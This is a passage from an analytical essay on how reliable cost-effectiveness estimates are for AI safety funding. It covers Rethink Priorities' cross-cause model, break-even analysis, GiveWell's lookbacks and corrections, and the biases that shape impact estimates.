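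The decision to give the AI fund nothing is robust to changes in the donor's attitude to risk, but not to changes in the estimated value of the fund's best outcomes. Few people would claim to know that value to within 40%, and raising it by less than that would be enough for the fund to match Sentinel Bio's risk-neutral score and possibly get the money.

At launch, the model reduced the cost-effectiveness of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes that work irrelevant. When a commenter on the launch post doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare given AI progress, Rethink Priorities staff replied with an informal sensitivity result, that even a 90% reduction would not move much more money to AI. This is reassuring, because the 40% came from informally asking several people. The walkthrough's scores suggest part of the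 reason for the small effect. A risk-neutral donor would have to reduce Sentinel Bio's score by just over 90% before the AI fund came out ahead, and no reduction to other funds helps a fund whose own score is negative.

The weight on the distant future matters far more. Staff confirmed that the results can be sensitive to whether a worldview gives any weight to effects more than 500 years away. In the risk-neutral example, that weight could fall from 0.1 to 10^−27 and Sentinel Bio would still beat GiveWell. Almost nobody has a view on whether the weight should be 10^−27 or zero. The fund limits this problem by including worldviews that ignore the distant future. Five of its 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

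### When a 20% credence decides everything

How much those worldviews help depends on how the model combines them. In the walkthrough, a donor has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. One method splits the money in proportion to credence, so $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by the donor's credence in each, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. GiveWell's average is about 19,800. Sentinel Bio's is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 minus 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30. Sentinel Bio therefore gets the full $10 million, even though the donor has 80% credence in a worldview in which its score is negative.

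If the donor's credence in the risk-neutral worldview were below about 4.4%, Sentinel Bio's average would be negative and GiveWell would get all the money. That threshold exists only because Sentinel Bio's sceptical score is negative. If that score were zero, a credence of one in 10^26 would be enough for Sentinel Bio to get all the money.

Rethink Priorities doesn't think any single method is clearly correct, so it gives each one a credence and averages the resulting allocations. This makes extreme results less likely, but the credences are judgement calls.

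### Later changes and known weaknesses

The model had changed considerably by November 2026. It had six aggregation methods, down from nine. Each worldview now has two separate factors for each period, one for the chance that effects fade and one for doubt about whether they are good or bad. Users can also set a different AI multiplier for each fund, including one above 1 if they expect AI to make that fund's work more effective.

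Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in how it divides the total risk of extinction between AI, pandemics and nuclear war can move significant portions of the money. It calls the 97.5th-percentile cutoff a judgement call and says a different cutoff would have changed the results. It also acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish between a fund whose extra projects are less likely to succeed and one whose extra projects are more likely to backfire, a distinction that matters a great deal to a cautious donor.

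Staff also assumed that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall. They did so partly because many people who work on catastrophic risk believe it and partly because it keeps the mathematics manageable. They acknowledged that the risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. In either case, Thorstad's argument about how risk affects the length of the future implies that preventing extinction now could be much less valuable.

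Some inputs for other causes are rough too. To estimate the current value of campaigns for cage-free hens, Rethink Priorities started from the average results of past spending, because it had no good figures for what the next dollar would achieve. It cut one of its two estimates by 70%, a figure it called a rough guess. When a reader asked about the resulting range of 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar, staff found a typo and corrected the upper end to 29.

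At launch in May, staff said they would soon release a detailed sensitivity analysis. In November, Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* still described it as in preparation. Webster reports that the fund's first distribution followed the model's recommended split. Rethink Priorities says many nearby splits are probably just as defensible, but that a fund has to choose one.

### Break-even analysis on the invented programme

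A funder with a much simpler model can do a useful sensitivity analysis by hand. Instead of trying different values for an input, the funder works out how far it would have to move before the decision changed. The invented programme costs $33 million per basis point, against a bar of $100 million, so its estimated benefit can fall by a factor of three before the funder should refuse it. If only one factor is wrong, the break-even values are:

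| Factor | Estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% |
| Share of that risk the research addresses | 20% | 6.7% |
| Chance the research succeeds | 5% | 1.7% |
| Share of the addressed risk removed on success | 10% | 3.3% |
| Chance nobody else would have done it | 30% | 10% |

The funder's decision now depends only on whether the chance of catastrophe is above 3.3%, so it doesn't matter whether the chance is 10% or 15%. Reasonable people disagree about whether it is above 3.3%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which would put the programme's cost at $111 million per basis point. The superforecasters' 0.38% would put it at $877 million. (Both forecasts exclude catastrophes that humanity survives, so they are somewhat too low for this purpose.) The decision is not robust for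 a funder who thinks either group could well be right.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes a plan to estimate 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs, partly to identify the most uncertain ones. A funder can compare these ranges with break-even values to see which inputs might change a decision. If the funder's range for the chance of success is 3% to 8%, the whole range is above the break-even value of 1.7%, so that input on its own is unlikely to change the decision. If the range for the chance that nobody else would have done the work is 5% to 60%, that input deserves more attention.

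Checking one factor at a time can be falsely reassuring, as it could with the lead scanner. If all five factors are a fifth lower than estimated, the cost rises to $102 million per basis point and the programme misses the bar. Someone slightly too optimistic about every factor could easily make errors of that size.

Break-even analysis also works for possibilities that the original table left out, such as harm. A 1% chance that the programme raises the risk by 30 basis points would cancel its expected benefit, but the funder should refuse the programme if that chance is above even 0.67%.

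### When to pay for more research on an input

More research on an input is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the programme's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the funder could instead buy 0.1 basis points by spending the $10 million at the funding bar.

- Without further research, the funder backs the programme and expects 0.3 basis points.
- If a study reveals that the chance is 9%, the funder backs it and expects 0.54.
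- If the study reveals that the chance is 1%, the programme is worth only 0.06, so the funder spends the money elsewhere and gets 0.1.

The study raises the expected result by 0.02 basis points, to 0.32, the average of 0.54 and 0.1. That gain is worth $2 million at the bar. If the two possibilities were 4% and 6%, the study would be worth nothing, because the funder should back the programme either way.

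Real studies are rarely so conclusive. A study that is right 75% of the time would also be worth nothing, because even after a discouraging result there would be a 25% chance that the true figure is 9%. The programme's expected benefit would then be 0.18 basis points, still well above the alternative. The study would have to be right more than about 92% of the time to affect the decision, and at 95% it would be worth around $800,000.

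Research is worth more when it guides more spending. Rethink Priorities makes this argument for its own model, writing that when allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, an improvement of 0.001% could justify spending a million on modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. A million-dollar model would have to improve the use of $200 million by 0.5% to pay for itself. The argument still holds, because 0.5% is a modest requirement if the model moves money between causes that differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness.

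The funder also has to be able to learn the answer. Knowing the chance of an AI catastrophe would be extremely valuable because it affects every AI safety grant, but no study can determine it. Following up 20 rejected proposals is much easier. If other funders went on to pay for 19 of them, the chance that nobody else would have done the work would look closer to 5% than 30%, and the funder should turn the programme down.

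## What happened when charity estimates were checked?

Grants are much easier to follow up in global health than in AI safety, because funders can count the children a charity reaches and survey the households it serves. GiveWell has published estimates, and corrections to them, since before 2010. The best-known early corrections made charities look worse, but GiveWell's recent reviews of its own grants have made some look better and others worse.

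### A hundredfold error in a spreadsheet

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a report funded by the Gates Foundation, put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year (a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). That made deworming the second most cost-effective health intervention in the report. GiveWell thought the figure was odd. In 2011, after months of correspondence with six researchers, it obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to $326.43, or 96 times as much, according to GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*.

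Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, a lasting cognitive impairment that roundworm can cause. For children aged 5 to 14 in Latin America, three of the errors affected it:

1. Whoever built the spreadsheet took the number of children at risk of the impairment for the number who had it. Only about 5% of those at risk have it, so this inflated the cases 20-fold.
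2. They applied a number meant for a million children to a group of 208,530, which inflated the cases about 5-fold again.
3. A published table had swapped the severity of this impairment with that of intestinal blockage. On a scale where 1 is as bad as death, the impairment got 0.463, close to blindness, when it should have got 0.024, the same as anaemia. That is a 19-fold error.

Together, these errors inflated the estimated benefit for that symptom more than 1,800-fold. The total estimate changed much less, because the errors for other symptoms were smaller and the swap had made intestinal blockage look too mild.

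Comparing the spreadsheet with the official total for roundworm would have revealed the problem. The spreadsheet's figures imply that the region's 110 million children of that age lost 11.2 million healthy years annually to this one symptom, while the official total for all roundworm symptoms in those children was 31,000. The chapter had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts, but GiveWell concluded that probably no expert had independently checked the calculation. GiveWell itself missed one of the five errors at first and made substantial mistakes in its early corrections.

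GiveWell thought the corrected figure for deworming was too high and gave its own best estimate as $30 to $80, which is about 9 to 23 times the published cost. An AI safety estimate could easily contain the same kind of mistake, and a funder would have few official totals to check it against.

### What would have happened anyway

VillageReach, a charity that improves the delivery of medical supplies, received over $2 million because of GiveWell's recommendation. In 2009 GiveWell credited the charity's pilot project with raising vaccination rates in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique, between 2002 and 2007. In 2012 GiveWell was less sure. *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* explains that vaccination had also risen sharply in neighbouring Niassa, and that both provinces might have spent money from international donors on vaccination. A lot of data also turned out to be missing for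 part of the period in which clinics seemed rarely to run out of vaccines.

Vaccination rates after VillageReach left in 2007 might have shown whether it had caused the earlier improvement, but VillageReach's own survey showed no clear fall, while a national survey showed one. GiveWell never found evidence that anyone else had caused the improvement, and it didn't calculate a new cost per life saved. It became less confident and ranked VillageReach below two other charities, but still called the pilot evaluation the best it had seen from a nonprofit studying its own programme.

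Better data changed GiveWell's estimate of the impact of bed nets. GiveWell had assumed that 5 to 10% of children would have nets without the campaigns it funds. After looking at surveys and talking to experts, it raised this to between 25 and 30%. This lowered the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25%, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. That is equivalent to a 25 to 33% increase in the cost per life saved, even though the price of the nets and the protection they provide did not change.

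The same mistake would matter much more for the invented AI safety programme. Its funder assumes a 70% chance that somebody else would have done the research. Raising that to 90%, roughly the same increase in percentage points as GiveWell made for nets, cuts the chance that nobody else would have done it from 30% to 10%, which reduces the estimated impact by two thirds.

### Forecasts compared with results

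GiveWell published its first "lookbacks" in 2025. These are reviews of past grants, typically two to three years after GiveWell made them. Staff put what they have since learned into a new cost-effectiveness analysis and compare the result with the original. GiveWell expresses cost-effectiveness as a multiple of giving cash to poor households, so 10x means ten times as much good per dollar. (Coefficient Giving's "x" is a different unit, and it treats about 9x on GiveWell's scale as equal to 2,000x on its own.)

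Seven of the grants that GiveWell has reviewed are:

| Grant | Forecast | In retrospect | Main reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: cash for vaccinating children, Nigeria | 11x | 25x | Half the cost per child |
| Fortify Health: iron in flour, India | 5x, or 8x at scale | About twice the forecast | Half the cost per person |
| Against Malaria Foundation: nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Not stated as a multiple | About the same or slightly better | – |
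| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | Not stated as a multiple | About the same | – |
| Evidence Action: iron supplements, India | 12x | 8x | New guess about the effect on coverage |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria | 24x | 2x to 11x | Less need, and more children already covered |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi | 7x | 5x, before worse news | Far fewer users |

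GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* describes reviews of two programs, one of which did better than expected and the other worse. GiveWell had expected its initial $17 million for New Incentives to prevent 4,300 deaths, and now estimates that it prevented 7,900. The cost per child was about $20 instead of $40, which GiveWell attributes to economies of scale, the charity's own efforts and the falling value of Nigeria's currency, though it hadn't studied their relative importance. For vitamin A supplements, it had expected the money spent in the first two years to prevent 2,200 deaths, and now estimates 450. Data collected since the grant indicated that fewer children were deficient than expected and that more would have received supplements anyway.

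Fortify Health planned to reach 83 mills selling flour on the open market within three years. In *Fortify Health*, its original case for the $8.2 million grant, GiveWell estimated a 40% chance that this would take twice as long. The charity expanded from seven mills to 125, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million.

### The chlorine dispensers

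In January 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for Evidence Action to install and maintain chlorine dispensers beside communal water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. By the end of 2023 the charity was running 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, at 92% of the expected cost. Its staff reported that 56% of people were chlorinating their water, compared with a forecast of 55%.

Then a separate study in Kenya found much lower use. Because it covered somewhat different villages and times, Evidence Action surveyed 69 Kenyan villages using both its usual monitoring and, at the same time, independent staff who tried to visit every household. The independent survey implied about 40% fewer users than the usual monitoring. GiveWell's September 2025 *Lookback* applied that reduction to Kenya and a guessed 25% reduction to the other two countries, which lowered the grant's estimated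 cost-effectiveness from 7x to 5x.

That guess was much too optimistic. An independent survey in Uganda and Malawi found about a third as many users as previously estimated, roughly 2 million instead of 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. If the benefits are proportional to the number of users, the original 7x falls to between 2x and 3x. GiveWell had already stopped funding the programme in Kenya because its funding bar had risen, and it then decided not to renew the rest. The programme was still helping people, and Evidence Action's *Following the evidence even when it's hard* acknowledges that the closures will affect hundreds of thousands of users.

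GiveWell doesn't think any single mistake explains the gap. Monitoring staff tested for chlorine by matching water samples to a colour wheel, so the results depended partly on judgement and lighting, and the staff worked for the charity they were evaluating. They also seem to have departed from the rules for choosing households. Small biases like these multiply, so five that each inflate the number of users by 20% would together inflate it about 2.5-fold, enough to turn 2 million into 5 million.

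### How much a lookback can check

GiveWell says it can't know with certainty how many lives a grant saved. A lookback replaces some guesses in the model with better ones and leaves others unchanged. For the dispensers, staff didn't collect new evidence on how much chlorination reduces child deaths. Their best guess is 6%, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 3 to 10%. If the true figure is 3%, the September lookback was also too favourable.

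A lookback can also contain mistakes. Twelve days after publishing its lookback on New Incentives, GiveWell discovered that it had underestimated the deaths prevented by all its funding for the charity, and it raised the figure from 27,000 to 45,000. That correction was nearly as large as the difference between its original forecast for the first grant and its final estimate.

Different staff can reach very different conclusions about the same grant. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the Indian iron supplements estimated 8x, with a range from 2x to 16x. Another GiveWell analysis, done to decide whether to renew the grant, estimated 19x. The forecast had been 12x, so the grant did worse than expected by the first estimate and better by the second. The two analyses made different assumptions about the burden of anaemia and about how many children would have received supplements without Evidence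 Action's help.

Surveys that Evidence Action commissioned found a 34-point rise in the share of children receiving the supplements, while government figures implied a 17-point rise. The government figures also rose about as fast in states where Evidence Action wasn't helping, though GiveWell doubts the quality of the government data. GiveWell couldn't compare either rise with a forecast because its original model didn't include an explicit one.

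Staff had made five yes-or-no predictions about that grant, each with 60% or 80% confidence, and all five came true. Three were about surveys and coverage. The other two were about whether GiveWell would later rate the programme above 8x and recommend expanding it. Those two are some evidence that GiveWell's judgements are consistent, but they aren't evidence that the grant worked.

The review of bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo came closest to measuring an effect directly. Campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after. Mortality was about 25% lower among those born after, very close to what GiveWell had expected. Alex Cohen, who leads the team that did the review, says in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that the data had been available earlier, but staff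 hadn't had time to use them. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed along with the campaigns.

The Tanzanian grant more closely resembles much AI safety work, because it paid for advice to a government instead of for medicine. The share of clinics stocking the antibiotic amoxicillin rose from about half to 90%, but the government had wanted to increase the supply anyway. GiveWell found that the supply of medicines the grant didn't target had also risen, but more slowly. Officials also described how the advisers had improved their forecasts of demand. GiveWell thinks the grant probably sped up the increase, but is much less sure of this than of the effect of the nets.

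### Looking for mistakes on purpose

In 2023 GiveWell staff tried to find flaws in the case for each of its four top charities, an exercise known as "red teaming". They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. They expected fixing these to add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 and remove a similar amount.

In December 2025 GiveWell estimated that the exercise had led it to make about $37 million of grants it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to not make about $20 million of grants it otherwise would have. Together these equal about 17% of the $340 million it granted in 2024. The figures are rough because they depend on what staff think they would have done without the exercise.

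Most of the change came from checking death and disease rates against more than one source. GiveWell found that it had underestimated malaria in Chad, and directed over $29 million there. It had overestimated malaria in the Nigerian state of Anambra, and chose not to renew a mosquito net campaign. Among the other corrections, the estimate for vitamin A fell by about 15% after GiveWell accounted for an antibiotic that many of the same children receive. New data on how slowly vaccination rates were rising without New Incentives raised that charity's estimate by 8 to 20%.

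A thorough search for errors changed roughly a sixth of the spending of an organisation that already took estimates seriously. Not all of the corrections lowered the estimates.

### Are the estimates too high on average?

Jonah Sinick, who volunteered on the deworming investigation and later worked at GiveWell, came to think that the best-looking estimates were consistently too optimistic. *On the robustness of cost-effectiveness estimates*, a reply to him, summarises his view. He had expected some regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, but found much more. He urged donors to prefer strong evidence of a smaller effect to weak evidence of a larger one.

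The early cases fit that view, but they aren't a random sample. GiveWell investigated the deworming figure partly because it looked too good, and such figures are more likely than most to be overestimates.

The seven grants in the table are a somewhat better sample. The geometric average of their ratios of result to forecast is about 0.8, so the typical grant did about 20% worse than forecast. This assumes that the two grants that went as expected count as 1 and Fortify Health as 2, and that vitamin A is judged by deaths prevented and the dispensers by their number of users, which was a third of the forecast. If the iron supplements count as 19x instead of 8x, the average is 0.9. The ratios vary by a factor of about 2.4, and with only seven grants, the true average could plausibly be from 0.35 to 1.8. That range is compatible both with no bias and with forecasts that are nearly three times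 too high.

These grants aren't a random sample either. GiveWell chose the first two partly because they were large or important, and it surveyed dispenser use in Uganda and Malawi because earlier results had worried it. GiveWell says its evaluations of programmes near the end of their funding are usually consistent with its expectations. The optimizer's curse also predicts a small average shortfall, since GiveWell funds the programmes with the highest estimates.

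The upward surprises matter because GiveWell may also have underestimated programmes it rejected, and nobody does lookbacks on those. Cohen recalls that the estimate for New Incentives was close to GiveWell's bar when staff first considered it. If they had been slightly more pessimistic, they would have rejected a programme that now looks twice as good as they thought, and they would probably never have found out.

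One of the largest upward revisions was to the benchmark, cash transfers. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that they were three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously estimated, as reported by GiveDirectly (2024), the charity that makes the transfers. A programme rated at 10x the old benchmark would be only about 3x the new one. GiveWell kept the old benchmark for the time being, and the revision did not change how the other programmes rank against each other. But it shows that a simple, well-studied programme can be underestimated for years.

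### When two funders estimate the same grants

Estimates can also be compared between evaluators, which doesn't require waiting for results. In 2022 and 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the impact of a sample of the other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's in 2025, almost the same as in 2022. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include more policy work and scientific research, its estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and roughly 3 times in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

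The close agreement on GiveWell's grants is partly a coincidence. GiveWell is more sceptical about evidence, which lowers its estimates, but it also counts secondary benefits such as higher incomes, which raises them. For the more speculative grants, the funders must judge how likely a policy campaign is to succeed and how long its effects will last, and GiveWell tends to be more pessimistic.

If two estimates differ by a factor of 3, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1.7 or more, but comparing them doesn't show which. The samples and the researchers also changed between the two years, so the jump from 1.27 to 3 may be partly due to chance. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both teams and raised the factor it uses to convert between their estimates from 1.18 to 1.6. It said it still doesn't take the estimates literally.

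### From charities to AI safety

The recent record gives only weak support to the claim that estimates for well-studied health programmes are too high on average. It gives more support to the claim that weaker evidence means larger errors, because the two funders disagreed much more about policy and research than about vaccines and nets. People often rely on both claims to argue that estimates for AI safety, where the evidence is much weaker, must be far too high.

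Larger errors can make an estimate too high or too low. Because of the optimizer's curse, the argument that estimates are too high is strongest for proposals that a funder picked from a long list for their high estimates. It is weaker for a project that looks good on a cautious estimate, or one that a funder had decided to support before anyone calculated its impact.

Randomised trials had tested whether vaccines, vitamin A and chlorine save lives, and the lookbacks mostly didn't change those results. The errors were in estimates of how much a programme cost, how many people used it, how many needed it and what would have happened without it. Estimates for AI safety projects depend on similar inputs, such as whether AI companies use a technique and whether another team would have developed it. If GiveWell's forecasts of these kinds of inputs were wrong by a factor of 2 to 5 despite its experience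 and data, a new funder shouldn't expect to do better.

An error that size could change the decision on the invented programme, whose estimated cost of $33 million per basis point is well below the $100 million bar. If the programme fell as far short of its estimate as the dispensers did, the cost would be about $100 million. If it fell as far short as the vitamin A grant, the cost would be $163 million, and the funder should have refused. If it did as well against its estimate as New Incentives, the cost would be about $15 million.

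Those calculations leave out the inputs for which AI safety has no trials, mainly the chance of catastrophe and how much the research can reduce it. So the typical 2.4-fold revision in global health is better treated as a minimum for the typical error in AI safety estimates than as an estimate of that error.

A donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets needs to know how much more inflated the estimates are for AI safety than for nets. Discounting only the AI estimates would be a mistake if both are too high by the same factor.

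AI safety funders could copy some of GiveWell's methods fairly cheaply. Since the dispenser grant, GiveWell has included outside surveys in all its recent water grants. A funder of safety research could pay someone independent to check whether AI companies use a technique, instead of relying on the team that developed it. It could also track whether companies adopt similar techniques it didn't fund, as GiveWell did with medicines in Tanzania. If companies adopted those just as quickly, the grant probably made little difference to adoption.

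## Who produces the estimates, and does it matter?

The people who overcounted chlorine dispenser users worked for the charity that ran the dispensers. In AI safety too, people who estimate a project's impact may want it to get funding, or may have joined the field because they already thought the risk was high. Favourable estimates may also be more likely to reach the public, and estimators may copy each other. These influences don't all bias estimates in the same direction, and they need different remedies.

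### Organisations that estimate their own impact

An organisation that is raising money has a reason to prefer high estimates of its impact, so its estimates will probably be too high on average, even if nobody lies. *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (Zhang, 2021) quotes a consultant whom a startup paid in the 1990s to analyse the cost-effectiveness of a medical device. When the consultant reread the resulting article about a decade after that work ended, they saw that almost every choice had slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. Similarly, raising each of the invented programme's five factors by a quarter would triple its estimated impact.

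There is good evidence of such a bias in medicine, where analysts calculate what a treatment costs per extra year of healthy life. Xie and Zhou (2022) compared 5,877 analyses and found that this cost was 33% lower in industry-sponsored analyses. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, which discusses their study, reports that 78.7% of the sponsored analyses put the cost below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* found that every company-sponsored analysis of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, favoured the sponsor's drug, even over competing statins.

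Companies may mainly pay for analyses of their best products, so part of the gap could reflect real differences between products. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* by comparing evaluations of the same educational programmes. The average effect was 1.7 times as large when the programme's developer had conducted or paid for the study.

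A bias of that size wouldn't change the decision on the invented programme. A 33% lower cost means 1.5 times as much benefit per dollar. If the programme's estimate were too favourable by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, its true cost would be $50 million to $57 million per basis point, still below the $100 million bar. However, trials limit how wrong a drug company's model can be, and nothing comparable limits an estimate of how much a research programme reduces the risk from AI.

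Nobody seems to have compared in-house and independent estimates for a large set of AI safety projects. Some organisations publish in-house estimates, such as the Center for AI Safety's models of its own programmes, but independent estimates are rare. The nearest evidence concerns careers advice. In 2018, 80,000 Hours reviewed how much it had influenced people's career plans. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy then asked some of those people more detailed questions, and some said 80,000 Hours had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed.

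### Estimates that stay private

Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation funder who expects a report whatever the outcome, but a developer can decide not to release one.

If people publish only favourable estimates, the published ones will overstate impact on average, even if everyone calculates honestly. Suppose many organisations run programmes that all really cost $100 million per basis point, and each can estimate its own cost to within a factor of 3. If only those with estimates below $100 million publish, about half will do so, and the median published figure will be $48 million.

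Nobody knows how much this happens in AI safety, because most estimates are private. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote in a reply to Zhang that the organisation still made many such estimates internally. The employee usually concluded that an AI project was nearly as likely to do harm as good, and so mostly funded work such as training and research. This is only one person's account, but if it is typical of private estimates, the public ones are an unusually favourable sample.

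Publishing an estimate can also expose an organisation to criticism, so one with an unimpressive estimate could reasonably decide that it is safer to publish nothing. Zhang used the charity ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, as an example of possible bias because an outside review had produced a lower figure than the charity's own. The reviewer objected that ALLFED was "uniquely transparent", not uniquely bad, and that its estimated impact was still large.

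### People who already think the risk is high

People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe, so asking them about the risk will produce higher figures than asking everyone who has considered it. Suppose people's guesses have a median of 1% and vary by a factor of 5, and only those who guess 5% or more join the field. About one person in six would join, and their median guess would be nearly 10%.

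This effect could be far larger than the bias from sponsorship. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The invented programme would cost $17 million per basis point using the first figure and $2.8 billion using the second. This comparison is extreme, since the institute chose those participants because they disagreed. But a funder that recruits all its evaluators from one side could easily reach the opposite decision from one that recruits from the other.

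We can't tell from the selection which side is right. People who join the field may have understood the evidence better than those who don't. To find out, researchers would need to record people's estimates before and after they studied the subject, and include people who then chose other careers. There seems to be no such study.

The people who build AI may be selected for the opposite belief, since someone who expects AI to be disastrous may not want to work on it. Schneier on Security's *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) cites a Pew study in which 56% of people who had written or presented AI conference papers expected AI to have positive effects on society. In a 2023 survey of 232 scientists, concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. The survey questions differed, and neither survey was about catastrophe, so this is only weak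 evidence about estimates of existential risk.

### Estimators who copy each other

Anchoring on other people's figures makes estimates too similar, and can make them too high or too low, depending on the first figure. Either a high or a low early estimate of AI risk could have spread through a community this way. A small example is the funding bar of $100 million per basis point, which Zhang suggested tentatively and others reuse.

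The 40% reduction that Rethink Priorities applied to work outside AI safety is another possible case. Its chief executive, Marcus Davis, consulted several people about it, including some at AI labs. If those people had all read the same forecasts, their agreement would mean little. Agreement can also sustain itself, as one commenter on Zhang's post described. People who consider newcomers naive for disagreeing with them about important topics will find that everyone they don't consider naive agrees with them.

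Language models make it very easy to produce new estimates. A model learns from published text, so it may repeat the figures people chose to publish, and asking it a hundred times won't provide a hundred independent opinions. Figures with no visible derivation are already circulating. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Research Value Model* puts the cost of AI safety work at $0.01 per year of healthy life on optimistic assumptions and $1,000 on pessimistic ones, a 100,000-fold range. It also gives current spending on safety research as about $500 million a year in one place and about $100 million in another. It is unclear whether a person or a language model wrote it, but either could copy one end of the cost range into a new report and omit the other.

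### The motivated-reasoning critique

Zhang, who worked at Rethink Priorities at the time, brought several of these worries together in a critique of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Zhang expected motivated reasoning (looking harder for reasons to believe what one would like to be true) to be worst where people have strong ideological reasons to favour an answer, get little feedback and rarely hear from respected outsiders who disagree. Zhang thought effective altruism had all three problems.

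If such reasoning is common, outside critics should mostly find errors that favour an organisation's preferred conclusion, and more careful analysis should usually lower its estimates. Zhang gave several examples. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, assumed in 2015 that 5% of its members would drop out each year, which proved too optimistic. Critics of Animal Charity Evaluators found mostly errors that made charities look better. Zhang called the whole argument "half-baked at best" and found hardly any public estimates for work on the long-term future, which includes much AI safety work.

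GiveWell does fairly well on this test, since its own search for mistakes raised some estimates and lowered others. Failing the test wouldn't prove motivated reasoning, because, as Zhang acknowledged in the comments, an organisation that honestly estimates 20 projects and picks the best two will tend to have overestimated those two (the optimizer's curse). An outside team could distinguish the explanations by re-estimating all 20. The average should barely change if the original errors were random, but fall if the organisation was too generous to every project. Random errors should also mean that the 18 rejected projects look slightly better the second time.

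Some replies gave counterexamples. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, had concluded that its early teaching achieved little and abandoned much of the curriculum. Another commenter suggested that some organisations aren't very good. Zhang replied that incompetence should cause errors in both directions, and called for a more careful check of whether it does. Zhang's reasoning is right if nobody selects projects by their estimates.

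A third commenter thought motivated reasoning was especially dangerous in work on the long-term future, because the most important part of the calculation is almost impossible to check. Someone can justify almost any project by saying it has a small chance of making a very good future more likely. Another commenter replied that anyone who accepts that goal still has to find the project that raises the chance most. That is a good answer in principle, but it provides little protection if nobody compares the projects.

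A year later, Zhang thought the post had probably not been worth the time. It had treated the movement as a single group, although a small number of people make the most important decisions, and it had criticised people's actions when inaction was arguably a bigger problem. Zhang did not retract the claim that the biases exist, and did not think giving up on numbers would help, since people can reason just as selectively in words, and others find that harder to catch.

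### The dispute over Rethink Priorities' staff

A similar argument took place in May 2026 in the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement of its Cross-Cause Fund. A commenter had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work. The commenter concluded that half of them had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The commenter thought the researchers' existing opinions could bias the result, because the team's model involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

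Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, which was why his published its assumptions. He said the researchers on the list were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that Claude had no access to unpublished work or people's personal donations. He asked for criticism of specific inputs instead. The commenter answered that the complaint was about the process, and that a team with more varied opinions would have been better.

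Specific criticism is more useful when an input is badly wrong, but it would probably miss the kind of bias that worried the commenter. The medical consultant's reviewers could inspect every input and still didn't notice that nearly all the inputs were biased in the same direction. Counting researchers by background is a poor substitute because it doesn't show the size or even the direction of a bias. Davis said that people from each field had told him the organisation was too friendly to the others. A fairer test would be to have a second team with different views choose its own inputs without seeing the first team's, and then to compare the two teams' recommended allocations. Davis said he wished other groups were building such models.

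Rethink Priorities also has financial ties to some of the funds in its model. It declares grants from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund. The last three account for five of the eight funds in the model. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell have also paid it to do research. One staff member advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund, but not on grants to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities says it plays no part in the funds' grant decisions and analyses every fund independently, although it asks them for data where it can. It charges no fee for managing donations, but depends on donors to pay for the research behind the fund.

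These ties could bias the model in favour of the organisation's own donors. The bias may have little effect on the ranking, because most of the funds have such a tie. It would matter more in a comparison with a fund that has none.

### Pressures toward low estimates

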